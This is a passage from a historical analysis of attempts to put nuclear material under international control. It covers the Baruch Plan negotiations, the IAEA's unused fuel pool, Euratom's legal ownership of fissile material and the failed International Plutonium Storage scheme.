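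The metaphor slightly overstates the loss, because the United States would have kept its plants and experienced staff and could probably have rebuilt a few bombs before the Soviet Union finished its first. But until it rebuilt them, it would have had nothing to offset the Soviet army in Europe, which was American officials' concern.

In 1947 the delegates tried to narrow their differences but could not agree on whether to call for "disposal" or "destruction" of the bombs. The first report had proposed disposal, meaning that governments would dismantle the bombs and use the fissile material for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union wanted destruction. It agreed that nobody should destroy the fissile material, but its amendment did not say who would hold it. The American delegate replied that control of this material was the real issue, since a country that kept it could make new bombs. The Soviet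 delegate would not discuss control separately from destruction, and the delegates failed to agree on what destruction meant.

The United States had briefly considered a looser timetable, in a December 1945 State Department draft that let work on one stage start before the previous stage was finished. Secretary of State Byrnes then left key passages on stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back. A flexible order might have let the two governments trade concessions on bombs and secrecy in smaller steps, though it would not have removed the imbalance between the two.

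### Inspection

The first report called for inspectors to have unimpeded access to every member's territory, even if national or local authorities objected. The second offered 21 detailed proposals meant to make this access tolerable, including rules on aerial surveys and on when inspectors would need a court warrant. Under these proposals, inspectors could still have visited any accessible place.

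Gromyko said in July 1946 that such inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty. Within months the Soviet position had softened, at least on paper. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes the change using cables from Stalin's personal papers. On 12 October the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, complained to Moscow about its "passive defense", which he thought weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin's permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. These bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

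In June 1947 Gromyko presented more detailed proposals, which Time described as "cut from old cloth". The Soviet Union would accept periodic inspections of declared plants but would not let inspectors live in the country. American officials thought the scheme was mostly bookkeeping, and the majority complained that it virtually ignored secret plants.

The offer was not absurd, since it resembled what the IAEA later did under the name of safeguards. But the majority was trying to prevent a bomb, and periodic visits to declared plants could at best have given warning of one. Nations would also have kept control of the plants, so the board's earlier objection that fear of cheating would itself produce cheating still applied in full.

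Inspection explains more of the failure than any clause about voting. Zaidi and Dafoe see the problem as structural, because monitoring thorough enough to convince the United States that there was no secret programme would also have exposed Soviet military weaknesses. They find it hard to imagine a scheme that avoided both dangers. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports one of the few private exchanges on record, from October 1946, the same month as Skobel'tsyn's letter. The Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told an aide to Baruch that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. The aide concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept inspection.

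### The veto

Baruch wanted no veto over punishment because he thought a violator could build a bomb before the Security Council could finish debating the violation. This was a reversal for the United States, which had supported the veto when governments drafted the UN Charter because it did not want others ordering American troops into action.

Several prominent Americans thought Baruch's insistence on removing the veto was pointless. Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse and a vote there would hardly matter. Wallace added that the other signatories would be free to respond as they thought necessary, including by declaring war. The Charter already recognised a right of self-defence against armed attack, which no veto could cancel. The American delegation relied on that right in a memorandum,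 and suggested that the treaty widen the definition of an attack to cover some preparations for one.

The critics had the stronger argument where the violator was a great power, since only the threat of war could have restrained it. Against a smaller country, the clause might have helped by stopping a protector from vetoing lesser penalties, but that benefit was modest compared with the offence the clause gave. Bechhoefer, a historian of postwar arms control whom Wu cites, thought the clause signalled to the Soviet Union that Washington was attacking the basis of the postwar settlement. He also thought it let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", without having to defend its position on control.

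Bechhoefer found one missed opening. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases", and nobody pressed the Soviet delegates on which cases they meant. Wu blames Baruch's rigidity, but Baruch had already resigned, so his successors must be at least partly at fault. The episode is also evidence against treating the veto as the main obstacle, because the dispute over ownership and inspection did not change even after the Soviet Union gave some ground on voting.

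It is also doubtful that the United States would have accepted being bound by its own clause. In June 1948 the Senate passed a resolution favouring limits on the veto over the peaceful settlement of disputes and the admission of new members. Its Foreign Relations Committee noted that no great power was willing to send troops into action without its own consent.

### Two governments that wanted the bomb

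Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons either. This is one man's recollection, but the programme's pace supports it. Accepting the American plan would have meant stopping work on a weapon the Soviet Union was about three years from testing, in return for relief from the danger of an American surprise attack.

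American officials misjudged this trade because they underestimated the Soviet programme. They estimated that the Soviet Union would need between 5 and 25 years to build a bomb. Groves believed Soviet ore was too poor to use quickly without a revolution in extraction methods. He told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1948 that Russia used axle grease where America used fine lubricating oils. Officials who expected the monopoly to last felt little pressure to bargain it away, and many assumed they could stay ahead in any race that followed.

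The monopoly they were protecting was also smaller than most of them knew. In January 1946 the United States had about seven bombs, while a military staff plan that month assumed 196. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the true number in 1947. Yet the bomb still looked indispensable because the army was shrinking. Bechhoefer judged that by January 1947 demobilisation had gone so far that Soviet acceptance of the American plan would have left the United States "naked". He thought this might explain why the Americans never described the later stages in detail, though he did not accuse them of insincerity.

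American behaviour gave the Soviet Union other reasons for doubt. The United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, less than a month after the talks opened. It never said which controls would have to be working before it gave up its weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it held for international control by mid-1946, and that both governments then negotiated largely for propaganda.

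Domestic politics narrowed the American position further. Truman had chosen Baruch mainly because Congress trusted him. To win the Senate's approval without a hearing, Baruch promised in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without the consent of Congress. He did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the board's plan, and took up the veto as his own issue. After telling the public how much it mattered, he could not easily back down. Wallace lost his place in the cabinet because of his public criticism. The scientists who supported international control spent much of their energy on a domestic fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme.

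Dropping the veto clause and offering a date for ending bomb production, as a more flexible negotiator might have done, would not have opened Soviet territory to inspectors. On the Soviet side, Stalin made the decisions himself.

### Whether agreement was possible

Zaidi and Dafoe, who study the episode for lessons about governing AI and other powerful technologies, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes and removing one would probably not have saved the talks. Better information and clearer policymaking would not have been enough either. They can imagine success only if history had been very different, for example if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equal in both conventional and nuclear strength, or if the Soviet Union had settled for a junior position in the world. One historian they cite speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn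 of 1945, more accommodating successors might have come to power.

The evidence fits this judgement well, though two of their cautions limit it. The episode is a single case, and one large shock might have changed its outcome. They therefore advise readers to learn more from how the participants reasoned and reacted than from the failure of the talks. Their sources on the Soviet side are also thin, so their account of Soviet motives is less well supported than their account of American ones.

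Some writers see more room for agreement. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had wanted to bring the Soviet Union into atomic development soon after the war ended, before suspicion hardened, and some historians think Washington approached Moscow too late. By the time Byrnes went there in December 1945, he had already settled a position with Britain and Canada, which could easily have looked to the Soviets like a conspiracy. Lieberman, another historian of the talks, suggests that if the United States had accepted Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence, the Soviet Union might have felt secure enough to admit foreign inspectors.

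In 1972, Wu considered Lieberman's idea impossible to prove or disprove. It at least addresses the right obstacle, since it offers the Soviet Union security in exchange for openness, which the American plan did not. But the cables Holloway describes give it little support. They show Stalin and Molotov adjusting the Soviet position on inspection to answer American criticism, and none of the cables contains a proposal to slow work on the bomb.

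## The 1950s: a voluntary pool at the IAEA and legal ownership by Euratom

The idea of a single owner for the world's nuclear industry faded after 1949. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French chemist who attended the UN talks and later represented France at the IAEA, attributes this to growing uranium resources and to more countries starting their own large nuclear programmes. His account is in *International Atomic Energy Agency*, the IAEA's 1997 collection of memoirs.

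The schemes that followed required much less of governments. The IAEA, which began work in 1957, could hold whatever fissile material its members chose to give it, but its pool stayed almost empty. Euratom, which six Western European countries created by a treaty signed the same year, became the legal owner of all the plutonium and enriched uranium in their civil industries, but left it with the companies and laboratories using it. This ownership is still in force.

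### Eisenhower's bank

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute natural uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a common stock. A new agency would store and guard the material and distribute it for peaceful uses, especially electricity generation. It would check only on material that it had received and passed on. Eisenhower considered this limit a great virtue because it avoided the argument over worldwide inspection that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

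The bank was also supposed to bring about gradual disarmament. Fischer says its central idea was to reduce American and Soviet stocks until neither country could deliver a knock-out blow. The agency could weigh each deposit as it arrived, so nobody would have to search Soviet territory. But a record of deposits would not show how much material a country had kept or was still making. Stocks would shrink only if governments deposited material faster than their plants produced it, and in the 1950s production far outpaced deposits. By Fischer's figures, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet arsenal from 50 to 1,700.

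American officials soon played down the disarmament purpose. In *Atoms for Peace*, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American negotiators, cite a May 1954 note in which the United States told Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, that it did not intend the proposal as a way to control atomic weapons. Molotov objected that the plan would spread stocks of weapons material around the world, since power reactors make plutonium. The American official Gerard Smith later recalled having to explain to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Molotov understood the technology better than Dulles did. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent this spread, the best answer the Americans had was that "ways could be found".

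Soviet reluctance also changed the design. If only Western countries contributed material, the bank would reduce their stockpiles but not the Soviet Union's. In November 1954 the American delegate at the UN therefore suggested that the agency act as a clearing house, matching requests with suppliers without taking custody of any material. The Soviet Union joined the negotiations in July 1955 and offered some uranium, and the Americans partly returned to the idea of a bank. The final Statute allowed the Agency to act as either a bank or a clearing house.

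### How the pool was meant to work

Under Article IX of the IAEA Statute, a member tells the Agency how much fissile material it is prepared to make available, and in what form. The member chooses the amount itself and agrees the other terms with the Agency. It can keep the material in its own store or, if the Agency consents, in an Agency depot. When the Agency asks for material, the member must deliver it without delay, normally straight to another member that needs it. The Agency can require delivery to itself only in quantities "really necessary" for work in its own facilities. According to Bechhoefer and Stein, the Soviet Union insisted on the word "really".

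A donor could therefore store and guard the uranium it had pledged until a reactor needed it. Each offer lasted one calendar year unless the Board of Governors, the Agency's executive body, decided otherwise, and the donor could change the quantity at any time with the Board's approval.

Some clauses of the Statute nevertheless prepared the Agency for large deposits. The Board could limit how much natural uranium the Agency accepted, but it had no such power over fissile material. South Africa's delegate explained that a right to refuse fissile material would have defeated the purpose of disarmament. The Statute required the Agency to protect its stocks against theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure", and to avoid concentrating large amounts in any one country or region, the 1946 idea of dispersal on a smaller scale. It also lists guards among the Agency's staff. Bechhoefer and Stein thought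 Vienna a poor site for a depot and suggested an island, where the staff could dump the material into the sea in an emergency.

A state that wanted material had to submit a project to the Board under Article XI. The Board would consider whether the project was useful, safe and properly funded, and whether the state was unable to obtain the material by other means. The state then signed an agreement not to use the help for any military purpose and to accept inspection. If the state broke the agreement and did not correct the breach, the Board could cut off supplies and call for the return of the material. The Board also had to report the breach to the Security Council. Bechhoefer and Stein pointed out that recovering misused material would ultimately depend on the cooperation of the state that had misused it.

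### Surplus plutonium

Article XII.A.5 covered the plutonium that reactors supplied through the Agency would produce. The Agency had to approve the reprocessing method, though only to prevent diversion and ensure safety. A state could keep the recovered plutonium it needed for research or for reactors it had or was building. The Agency could require the state to deposit the rest "in order to prevent stockpiling".

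Suppose a state recovers 100 kg of plutonium and its reactors need 30 kg. The Agency can demand the other 70 kg. If the state later starts building a reactor that needs 40 kg, it can ask for that amount back, and the Agency must return it promptly for use under safeguards. The Agency can check that the reactor exists and needs the plutonium. As long as the state keeps its agreement, the article gives the Agency no power to refuse because it distrusts the government or expects a war.

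An earlier draft had given the Agency almost complete control over this plutonium. India objected that the Agency could then decide forever which states got fissile material, perhaps for political or economic reasons unrelated to security. The United States replied that plutonium had few peaceful uses at the time, so if states could keep all of theirs, idle stocks of weapons material would build up in many parts of the world. This dispute and a related one over accounting for natural uranium took up about half of the debates at the conference on the Statute. According to the IAEA memoirs, Goldschmidt and the Swiss delegate, August Lindt, were responsible for the compromise. It gave India a right to get plutonium back on request and gave the United States a test of present need.

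Bechhoefer and Stein expected states to hand over most of their plutonium under this rule, since so few reactors could use it. But the rule applied only to the Agency's own projects and to arrangements whose parties had asked the Agency to apply safeguards, so a state that bought its reactor elsewhere did not have to hand over any plutonium. In the late 1970s, governments tried to create an international plutonium store based on this unused rule.

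### Payment

Article XIII required the Board to agree with each contributor on reimbursement, unless the two sides decided otherwise. The Statute does not specify whether contributors would sell or lease their material to the Agency. Bechhoefer and Stein approved of this omission because they thought the legal form mattered little as long as safeguards applied.

They were more worried about the price. Article XIV.E required the Board to charge recipients enough to cover the Agency's costs for the materials and services it supplied, including storage and handling. These charges would make nuclear electricity more expensive, and states would avoid the Agency if a direct supplier charged less. The United States could also lower the effective price of its own fuel by buying the plutonium that American plants later recovered from it. The Agency had no profitable use for plutonium, so it couldn't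 make the same offer. Bechhoefer and Stein proposed that contributors sell to the Agency below cost, which would have meant subsidizing a competitor to their own direct sales.

### What members pledged and what arrived

Britain offered 20 kg of uranium-235 in November 1954, and the Soviet Union offered 50 kg in July 1955. In October 1956 the United States offered 5,000 kg and promised to match whatever other members made available up to July 1960. Matching the British and Soviet pledges would add 70 kg. Canada, India, Portugal, South Africa and Sri Lanka offered source material, the Statute's term for natural uranium and thorium.

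These amounts were too small to affect the arms race. The Soviet Union offered 50 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which is less than one significant quantity by the standard the IAEA later adopted. The American offer was about 67 significant quantities if the uranium was low-enriched, as most people assumed. But it came from 20,000 kg that the government had already set aside in February 1956 for civil programmes in friendly countries, so the American pledge took nothing more from the weapons stockpile.

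Almost none of the material reached the Agency. Fischer, who served there from 1957, records only gram quantities of fissile material, which the United States supplied much later to the Agency's laboratory. The Agency never acquired a store for nuclear material, recruited guards or drew up a scale of charges. Fischer describes Articles IX and XIII and several related provisions as dead letters.

The Agency had slightly more success as a broker. Its first project, in 1959, supplied about three tonnes of Canadian natural uranium to Japan for a research reactor. It later arranged the supply of other research reactors and their fuel, as well as power reactors for Mexico and Yugoslavia. The equipment and fuel went directly from the manufacturer, usually American, to the buyer. Fischer calls the Agency's part in the two power reactor deals a legal fiction, which let the buyers avoid dealing openly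 with a superpower.

### Why suppliers bypassed the Agency

The countries that founded the Agency also competed with it. By the end of 1958 governments had signed 68 bilateral agreements for nuclear assistance, of which the United States had signed 45, Britain 12, the Soviet Union 9 and Canada 2. The Statute did not prohibit these agreements. When the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky asked in 1954 whether the new agency could veto transfers between states, the United States answered that the agency would control only material set aside for its own projects.

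The bilateral route was usually simpler for a buyer because it avoided a project review by the Agency's board of 23 governments, which was slow and quarrelsome in the early years. The board held 84 meetings in roughly its first nine months, and spent 25 meetings on whether to hire the first safeguards staff. American agreements also generally promised fuel for at least five years, compared with the one-year offers in the Statute. A power station needs fuel for decades, so this difference alone would have put off a careful buyer.

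Suppliers liked bilateral agreements because they could decide who received their uranium. The Agency had to consider requests from any member, whatever its alliances, and the Statute forbade it to attach political conditions of its own. Many members of the US Congress did not want American uranium to end up in the Soviet Union or its allies. Both superpowers were also offering reactors to win other countries' support. Senator John Pastore warned that if the Soviet Union was first to bring atomic energy to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle". A pool would have helped little in this contest, because Article IX did not let contributors require that their uranium go to a particular project. Sterling Cole, the American who was the Agency's first head, unsuccessfully demanded that Washington stop undercutting it.

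The pool's designers had also assumed that uranium would remain scarce and that demand for reactor fuel would soon be high. The United States had brought Australia, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa into the negotiations because they produced uranium. But supplies grew and nuclear power developed slowly. The Agency admitted in its report for 1958–59 that nuclear electricity was not yet economically attractive except in special circumstances. Few states needed a common reserve while suppliers had uranium to spare and were eager for customers.

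Of these reasons, the suppliers' wish for control probably mattered most, because it came first. The United States signed its first agreement under the new policy, with Turkey, in May 1955, more than two years before the Agency opened, when most people still expected uranium to be precious. More demand for fuel might have given the Agency more work as a broker, but Congress would still have had the same reasons to keep the uranium under American control.

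The bilateral agreements did give the Agency its other role, inspection. Most of the American agreements said the Agency would eventually take over inspection, and in the 1960s suppliers and buyers began asking it to do so. Suppliers could choose their customers and leave the checking to an international body. From 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA safeguards, made inspection a much larger task. The Agency did not have its own fuel reserve in storage until 2019, in Kazakhstan.

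Euratom's members were slow to come under IAEA inspection. In 1958 the United States accepted Euratom's safeguards as a substitute for the IAEA's, which Fischer considers the most serious blow the young Agency suffered.

### Euratom as owner

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Euratom Treaty in March 1957. They already belonged to a common authority for coal and steel. They first considered a more ordinary commercial system, according to a 1956 intergovernmental report that Bechhoefer and Stein reproduce in part. The new organisation could buy nuclear fuel and resell it to users, but it would lease the fuel in certain cases, such as when the user preferred a lease or the fuel was especially dangerous, like highly enriched uranium. The Treaty dropped the distinction between sale and lease and made common ownership the general rule.

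The rule is in Articles 86 to 91. Under Article 86, the Community, the legal body that the Treaty created, owns "special fissile materials" that anyone in the member states produces or imports and that are subject to Euratom's safeguards. The term covers plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched to any level, so it includes ordinary reactor fuel. But Article 87 gives anyone who has properly acquired such material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to the Treaty's rules on safeguards, supply and health.

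Articles 88 and 89 provide for an account in which two entries cancel out. If a power company imports fuel worth 10 million, the Community becomes the owner and owes the company 10 million. Because the company keeps the fuel, it owes the Community the same amount. The Community could therefore own the reactor fuel in its member states without paying for it. If the fuel later rises or falls in value, the company takes the gain or loss.

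Under Article 90, the member governments can adjust the ownership rules by unanimous agreement if new circumstances require it. Article 91 leaves everything else, including natural uranium and the plants, to national property law.

This arrangement was less strange in 1957 than it looks now, because the US government owned all fissile material in the country. Private companies leased fuel for their reactors until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

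Under Article 84, Euratom's safeguards do not cover material that a member is processing for military use or has placed in a military establishment, and the Community owns only material that is subject to safeguards. Euratom's inspectors check that material is used as declared, but Euratom doesn't require the use to be peaceful. These rules mattered to France, which had decided in 1952 to build large plutonium-producing reactors and tested a bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union argued at the IAEA that nothing could cancel Euratom's "military character". In 2005 the European Court of Justice confirmed that the Treaty as a whole does not apply to military uses.

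### The Supply Agency and the deposit of surpluses

The Treaty also set up a Supply Agency, which the European Commission supervises. The Agency has a right of option, or first refusal, on nuclear material produced in the member states, and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for material from inside or outside the Community. Under these rules, every power company would have bought its fuel from a single public dealer, but since 1960 buyers and sellers have negotiated contracts directly and sent them to the Agency to conclude.

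The Supply Agency can still refuse contracts or impose conditions on them. In the 1990s it used this power to limit imports of cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union, so that European utilities would not depend too heavily on one region. The German operator Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems challenged the agency's decision on one such contract, but the European courts upheld the decision. The contract was for natural uranium, which the Community does not own.

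Article 80 resembles the IAEA's rule on surplus plutonium. The Commission may order holders to deposit fissile material that they have recovered or obtained as a by-product and that is neither in use nor ready for use. They can deposit it with the Supply Agency or in any other store that the Commission can supervise, and they get it back on request, without having to show that a reactor is waiting for it. The article did not prevent large stocks of separated plutonium from building up at reprocessing plants in Britain and France.

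### What ownership changes

One way to test the effect of ownership is to compare the Community's powers over natural uranium, which it does not own, with its powers over plutonium and enriched uranium.

| Power of the Community | Natural uranium | Enriched uranium and plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the material and the records | Yes | Yes |
| Exercise an option or decide on a supply contract | Yes | Yes |
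| Withdraw the material from a company that breaks safeguards rules | Yes | Yes |
| Order the deposit of a surplus | No | Yes, if recovered or obtained as a by-product |
| Keep the profit if the value rises | No | No |

Only the deposit power differs, and it does not require ownership either, since the IAEA Statute gave the Agency a very similar power without making it an owner.

Ownership has had some effect on the Community's external relations. In 1978 the European Court of Justice ruled that member states could not join a convention on protecting nuclear material against theft without the Community, and it gave the Community's ownership of the material as one of its reasons. If a government seized plutonium, a judge might also give weight to the fact that the plutonium belonged to someone else. But the plutonium would already be in that government's territory, probably in a store belonging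 to one of its own companies or agencies.

Britain's departure from Euratom is a more direct test of what the Community's legal ownership meant. Britain joined in 1973 and left both Euratom and the European Union in January 2020, with a transition period to the end of that year. It held more than 100 tonnes of separated civil plutonium, as well as the fuel for its power stations. If the Community's ownership had carried real control, the two sides would have had to negotiate over who got the material and what Britain should pay for it.

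Under Article 83 of the Withdrawal Agreement, fissile material in Britain ceased to be Community property at the end of the transition and became the property of whoever already had the right to use and consume it. Nobody had to move any of it. Replacing Euratom's other functions was harder. Britain had to set up its own safeguards inspectorate, sign new agreements with the IAEA and arrange the legal basis for continued nuclear trade with countries such as the United States and Canada.

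Article 83 made a special rule for material in Britain that belonged to users in the remaining member states. The Community lost its title to this material too, but it kept the right to order that the material be deposited and to contract for its supply to Britain or other outside countries. It also kept the other rights it had held as owner. The negotiators thus removed the Community's title but left its powers in place, which confirms that the powers had never depended much on the title.

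### Why the six governments agreed

Member governments accepted the Community's legal ownership because it took away little that they wanted to keep. Companies could use their fuel as if they owned it, and France could go on building a bomb. Unlike the 1946 plan, Euratom let governments keep their plants, their stocks and any profits from a rise in fuel prices.

Inspection was a greater concession. Euratom's inspectors have access at all times to the places, records and people that handle civil material. The six could accept this more easily than the Soviet Union could because they were military allies, so inspectors who learned about a neighbour's industry would not be identifying targets for an enemy. France and its smaller neighbours also gained a close view of nuclear work in West Germany, which they had good reason to want twelve years after the war.

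Although the six governments were allies and shared common institutions, they did not give Euratom custody of their material. They allowed it to order the deposit of surpluses, but the holder could ask for the material back. If one of the six had decided to use its civil plutonium for weapons, the plutonium would have been in its own stores, and Euratom's inspectors would have been there to report the diversion.

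## International Plutonium Storage: depositing surplus plutonium and getting it back

Between 1978 and 1982, an IAEA group tried to design International Plutonium Storage (IPS), a worldwide counterpart to Euratom's rule on depositing surplus plutonium, possibly with more say for the custodian. IPS would have applied the clause on surplus plutonium in the Agency's Statute, which had gone unused since 1956. States would have deposited separated plutonium that they did not currently need and withdrawn it later for reactors or research. The group's members never agreed on what the Agency could demand before releasing the plutonium.

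### The expected surplus

In the 1970s several industrial countries, including France and Japan, expected uranium to become scarce and planned to rely on fast breeder reactors, which turn uranium-238 into more plutonium than they consume. A breeder needs plutonium for its first fuel, and the main source was spent fuel from ordinary reactors, so countries had to build reprocessing plants to separate the plutonium first. If the breeders then arrived late, the plants would go on separating plutonium before any breeder could use it. Power companies could also mix the plutonium with uranium and burn it in ordinary reactors, which was called thermal recycle, but that would send plutonium to every country with such a reactor.

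In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Meanwhile, the oil crisis was pushing governments to plan many more nuclear plants. An expert group that reported to the IAEA (2005) recalled that people were particularly anxious at the time about how many countries would soon be reprocessing spent fuel.

*International Plutonium Management*, a 1977 article in the IAEA's bulletin, pointed out that the Agency's safeguards inspectors accounted for plutonium meticulously but could not stop a state from producing or stockpiling it. A state with a large legal stock could make a bomb soon after deciding to. Theft was another worry. Kupp (1983), in *Purpose and Objectives for International Plutonium Storage*, called separated plutonium in a bottle, tank or canister an easy target for diversion and also mentioned terrorist attack.

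Nobody knew how large the surplus would be. The PRC's *Nonproliferation Planning Assumptions* (1980), a since-declassified paper that American officials wrote for President Carter, gives a wide range of estimates for Western Europe and Japan. If every project kept to its schedule, plutonium from reprocessing would exceed the needs of breeders and other advanced reactors by as much as 100 tonnes in 1990 and over 350 tonnes in 2000. That 350 tonnes is almost 44,000 significant quantities of 8 kg each. If new plants opened late and ran at less than a third of their capacity, there would be little or no surplus. An intermediate case gave about 160 tonnes in 2000, with 100 in Europe and 60 in Japan.

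Operating experience supported the lower figures. France's commercial plant had run at less than a quarter of its capacity since 1972, and Japan's pilot plant had been idle for longer than it had operated.

### From a staff study to three alternatives

The Agency first considered sharing the reprocessing plants themselves. In 1975 it began a study of regional centres, where several countries would use one plant and its stores. According to Berkhout, the study group found in 1977 that such centres could cut the cost of the main services by a factor of two to three for countries starting small programmes. Nobody built one, and foreign customers could rely instead on British and French companies, which signed large reprocessing contracts in 1978 and 1979.

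An international plutonium store didn't require a shared plant. In June 1976 the Agency's Director General asked a small group of staff to examine whether the Agency could use its right to require deposits, and by late 1977 they had tentatively concluded that it might be time to do so. They expected most separated plutonium to be in Western Europe through the 1980s and beyond. They thought a store would cost little by the Agency's standards, but doubted that the Agency would pay for one itself. They also wanted the same rules for all states, covering the release of plutonium for domestic use as well as for export. Covering domestic use was ambitious because a state would then need international approval to put its own plutonium into its own reactor.

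The Director General convened the Expert Group in December 1978. Any member state could join, and 24 countries were taking part by 1980. The PRC paper names Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, the Netherlands and Sweden among those that wanted a storage scheme within a year or two. Brazil wanted one because the enrichment company Urenco could not ship fuel to it until a scheme existed.

West Germany and Argentina worried that the scheme would be too restrictive. West Germany wanted to be certain of getting its plutonium back. American officials suspected that West Germany also disliked French plans to use the store to control plutonium within Euratom while keeping some French civil plutonium out.

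For three years the Expert Group worked on a single design. In early 1982 a group of developing countries proposed a less restrictive one (de Montmollin 1983, *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage*). Turrentine, who worked for the American arms control agency, wrote in *International Plutonium Storage* (1983) that some participants "broke ranks". The original design became Alternative A and the new one Alternative B. Three other countries responded with a third design, stricter than A. The remaining members, mostly countries with advanced nuclear programmes, presumably still supported A. The group finished in October 1982, and its report to the Agency's Board of Governors presented all three alternatives without recommending one.

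### How the store would have worked

A state would begin by registering its separated plutonium with the Agency. Registration would have added the most oversight in countries that already had nuclear weapons, because they did not have to accept IAEA safeguards and held most of the material. Of the 15 tonnes or more that the American officials counted in Western Europe and Japan in 1980, only 2 or 3 were in countries without nuclear weapons.

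The state and the Agency would then have to agree on how much of the plutonium was excess. The group began by assuming that excess meant anything beyond current requirements for safeguarded use in reactors, fuel production and research. The amount therefore depends on how long a period "current" covers. Suppose a state has 500 kg and its fuel plant uses 200 kg a year. If current requirements cover one year, 300 kg is excess. If they cover two years, the excess falls to 100 kg, and at two and a half years there is none. A fuel plant needs some plutonium in stock, but no technical fact determines how much.

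Planned reactors raise a similar problem, because the Statute does not count them. A state separating plutonium for a breeder it hoped to start building in ten years would have had to deposit all of it, even if it saw that plutonium as the purpose of its energy policy.

Surplus plutonium would go into a store in a host state. The Agency had no store of its own, so the vaults at reprocessing plants were the obvious choice. In 1982 the minister John Moore told the House of Commons that Britain did not expect to take in plutonium separated abroad (Hansard 1982). But British plants also reprocessed foreign fuel, so a British store could still have held plutonium belonging to Japan.

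An international body can hold material in someone else's building only by sharing control of access. The simplest form of dual control is a vault with two locks, where the plant's operator holds one key and the Agency holds the other. The operator could not secretly remove plutonium, and the Agency could not take it away or keep the operator out of the rest of the plant. The host state could still break the Agency's lock, but it would have to do so openly.

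The owner of the plutonium might need another government's consent in addition to these two keys. The United States had consent rights over almost all the spent fuel in Japan, and it claimed the same rights over plutonium from that fuel. If Japan had deposited such plutonium in Britain, it could have needed the agreement of the Agency, the British operator and the American government before using it.

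To withdraw plutonium, the owner would submit what the stricter proposals called a "statement of use", showing that the purpose was legitimate and peaceful. The Agency could check this statement only if it named the reactor, the fuel plant, the quantity and the dates. Inspectors could then check whether the reactor existed, whether its design could take plutonium fuel and whether the amount matched, but they could not establish what the government meant to do in five years.

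Owners also had a technical reason not to leave plutonium in storage for long. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays with a half-life of about 14 years into americium-241, which emits penetrating radiation and makes the plutonium harder to turn into fuel. A long dispute over release would therefore have cost the owner money even if the owner won.

After release, the Agency would have had to check that the plutonium went to the destination given in the statement. The PRC paper notes that existing safeguards were not designed to do this. Inspectors would have had to follow a particular batch to a particular reactor. The Agency could also have made release conditional on a guarantee against explosive use and on better physical protection.

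The plutonium would have been most vulnerable to theft after it left the store and before it entered the reactor, because fresh plutonium fuel lacks the intense radioactivity that protects spent fuel.

### One stock of 500 kg under each alternative

Suppose a country without nuclear weapons separates 500 kg of plutonium and needs 200 kg for this year's fuel. A year later it asks for the other 300 kg, which is about 37 significant quantities. Berkhout describes the two extremes the group considered, a voluntary register and a system that kept all plutonium continuously under IAEA control. Alternative A lay between them. Its column in the table is less certain than the others because it rests on the American account of the group's single draft in 1980.

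| | Alternative B | Alternative A | The stricter alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first year | The state decides what to register as excess, which may be 300 kg or less | The state uses 200 kg and deposits 300 kg | All 500 kg comes under Agency control, and the state must justify taking out 200 kg |
| The request for 300 kg | The Agency returns it at once | The state specifies an immediate use, and the Agency verifies that use | The state submits a statement of use, and the Agency assesses it before releasing anything |
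| The reactor is five years from completion | Makes no difference | The use is not immediate, so the Agency has grounds to object | The Agency can refuse until the reactor needs fuel |
| The papers are in order, but the Agency distrusts the government | Makes no difference | The Agency releases the plutonium and checks its use | The Agency could refuse only if its charter let it judge motives as well as need |

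Alternative B adds little to safeguards, because the custodian has no power over the plutonium's release. The Agency learns how much surplus plutonium the state is willing to declare, and other governments learn that the state has asked for it back.

The stricter alternative would have stopped a state from withdrawing 300 kg of plutonium for a reactor that did not exist. It would have done less to stop a state with a real reactor from submitting a plausible statement, collecting the plutonium and diverting it before it reached the reactor.

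Even the 200 kg for the first year's fuel amounts to 25 significant quantities. To limit each withdrawal to one significant quantity, the Agency would have to release 8 kg about once a fortnight and wait for each lot to enter the reactor before sending the next. A fuel plant could not easily work like that. A plutonium store can keep a country's stock from growing to hundreds of bombs' worth, but a country that uses plutonium as fuel will still hold at least one bomb's worth.

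### Why governments did not agree

According to Berkhout, the main dispute was whether the Agency should have the right to withhold plutonium if it was not satisfied that the use was peaceful. If it did, foreign officials could leave a country that had spent heavily on reprocessing without fuel for its reactors. West Germany demanded certainty that deposited plutonium would be returned, so the worry was not confined to developing countries. European states had also argued that safeguards and their own guards were already enough.

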